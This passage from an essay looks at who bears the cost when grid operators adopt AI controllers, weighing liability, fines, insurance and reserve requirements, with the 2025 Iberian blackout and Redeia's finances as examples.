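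Spain had been having national blackouts far less often than that. The spending was still defensible at first, because nobody had yet fixed the weaknesses that caused the blackout, so another was more likely than usual. It also cost each household little, about 3 cents a day for a typical customer that October, according to Red Eléctrica's *‘Reinforced’ scheduling accounts for 2.34% of total electricity system costs* (2025). The case for continuing it weakens as automatic voltage control spreads.

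For most blackouts, expected value is probably a good enough rule, provided that the damage estimate includes deaths and the extra harm of long outages. Extra caution makes more sense where recovery is in doubt, for example if a failure could destroy many transformers that take more than a year to replace. If the damage estimate already grows with the square of the number of regions affected because neighbours cannot help, adding a further penalty for large accidents for that reason would count the same harm twice.

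### Who keeps the savings and who bears the loss

So far the calculation has treated the country as one decision-maker, but usually a company decides whether to install an AI system. Suppose the system saves S a year and adds D to the expected damage, of which the company pays a fraction f. The country gains only if S is greater than D, but the company gains whenever S is greater than f × D. In the example, D is $74 million. If the company pays a tenth of the damage, it profits from any saving above $7.4 million, so it would profit from a system that saves $40 million even though the country would lose money overall.

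The public does receive some of the savings. Regulators set the prices that many grid companies charge, and can lower those prices at the next review if costs have fallen. This makes the system a better deal for the public, but it does not make the company pay for more of the damage.

A company that paid for all the damage in its own region would still take too much risk. Suppose nine regions share a controller and a tenth is deciding whether to join. If all ten fail together, the damage is 100 units, or 10 in each region. Joining raises the tenth region's expected damage from 0.01 to 0.10 units a year. It also raises expected damage in each of the other nine from 0.09 to 0.10, because they lose a neighbour that could have helped. Total expected damage rises by 0.18 units a year, and half of that increase falls on the other nine regions, which had no say in the decision.

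In Spain, the loss has so far fallen mainly on parties other than the grid company, Redeia. Redeia (2026) reported a net profit of nearly €506 million for 2025, the year of the blackout, in line with its forecasts. According to Ara, consumers, companies and the government are paying for the grid's more cautious operation.

### Liability

The most direct remedy is to make companies pay for the damage they cause, which raises f towards 1. This can work when the cause is clear. In 2016 a short circuit at a substation cut power to a refinery near Bilbao for 12 minutes and halted the plant. Sur in English's *Spanish energy company Repsol sues Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa for 120 million* (2026) reports that a court ordered the utility Iberdrola to pay €17.88 million, and that Spain's supreme court upheld the ruling in 2022.

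Liability works less well for a blackout with many causes. *A Look Back at the Iberian Peninsula Blackout on April 28, 2025* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026) says that "no one is entirely to blame, and everyone is partly to blame". Spain's competition regulator opened nearly 100 proceedings, but insurers trying to recover their money still had trouble working out whom to sue (González, 2026, *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*). The oil company Repsol has sued three utilities and Red Eléctrica for about €120 million. Industry sources expect the disputes to take more than two years. With AI, a court might also have to divide the blame among the operator, the software's supplier and whoever provided the data.

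Fines would cover only a small part of the damage from the blackout. Red Eléctrica faces a fine of at most €60 million, according to Renascença's *Espanha. Supervisor responsabiliza Red Eléctrica por falha grave no apagão* (2026). That is about 12% of its parent company's profit for the year and 15% of the lowest estimate of the damage. Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reports that the first fines the regulator has proposed are for minor infringements, which are capped at €600,000.

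Larger penalties would eventually exceed what a company owns. A $100 billion judgment would equal more than 150 years of Redeia's profits. Redeia would go bankrupt long before it finished paying, so it has no more financial reason to prevent a $100 billion accident than one just large enough to bankrupt it.

### Insurance

A government could require operators to insure against the damage they might cause to others. In the example, a fair premium would be $83 million a year with the shared controller and $9 million with separate ones. The operator would then see the difference in cost every year instead of only after an accident, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect the software.

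However, insurers have as few past failures to learn from as everyone else. They also depend on their customers not all making claims at once. More than two regions would almost never fail in the same year if they had separate controllers, but with a shared one, the insurer has to be able to pay $8.3 billion at any moment, which is a hundred years of premiums. If investors wanted 5% a year for keeping that money available, the annual premium would rise by over $400 million. Large insurers could reduce this increase by pooling the risk with many unrelated ones, but some would probably refuse to cover it or limit what they pay.

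Insurance can also weaken a company's incentive to be careful. In 2025 Iberdrola told investors that its policies would cover any customer claims, according to El Español's *Las petroleras cifran en 255M las primeras reclamaciones por el apagón* (2025). Unless the premium depends on the company's precautions, such a policy protects it from the consequences of taking too few.

Customers can buy their own insurance, which pays sooner than a lawsuit. The Olive Press (2026) calls this the realistic route to compensation for ordinary people in Spain. But insurance doesn't change the operator's behaviour unless insurers recover the money from the operator. It also leaves much of the loss uncovered. In Texas, insurance covered an estimated $10–20 billion of the $80–130 billion lost.

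### Reserve requirements

Regulators can instead require operators to keep a minimum amount of spare generation, whatever their software forecasts. This prevents some blackouts rather than compensating people afterwards, and nobody has to prove who was at fault. It also works for accidents that would bankrupt the company. The 750 MW reserve in the earlier forecasting example could serve as the minimum.

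The main objection to a fixed minimum reserve is that customers pay for it every day, and a regulator who will be blamed for a blackout but not for high bills may demand too much. A fixed minimum also weakens the incentive to improve forecasts, because an operator with better forecasts cannot save money by cutting its reserve below the minimum. Regulators could lower the minimum for operators whose forecasts prove accurate in extreme weather, but such weather is so rare that they would have little evidence to judge by.

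Spare power stations also don't help with some failures. They can cover a bad forecast, but if a faulty controller runs them too, they may shut down with everything else. A reserve requirement for a shared controller would have to specify that some spare capacity can run without that controller.
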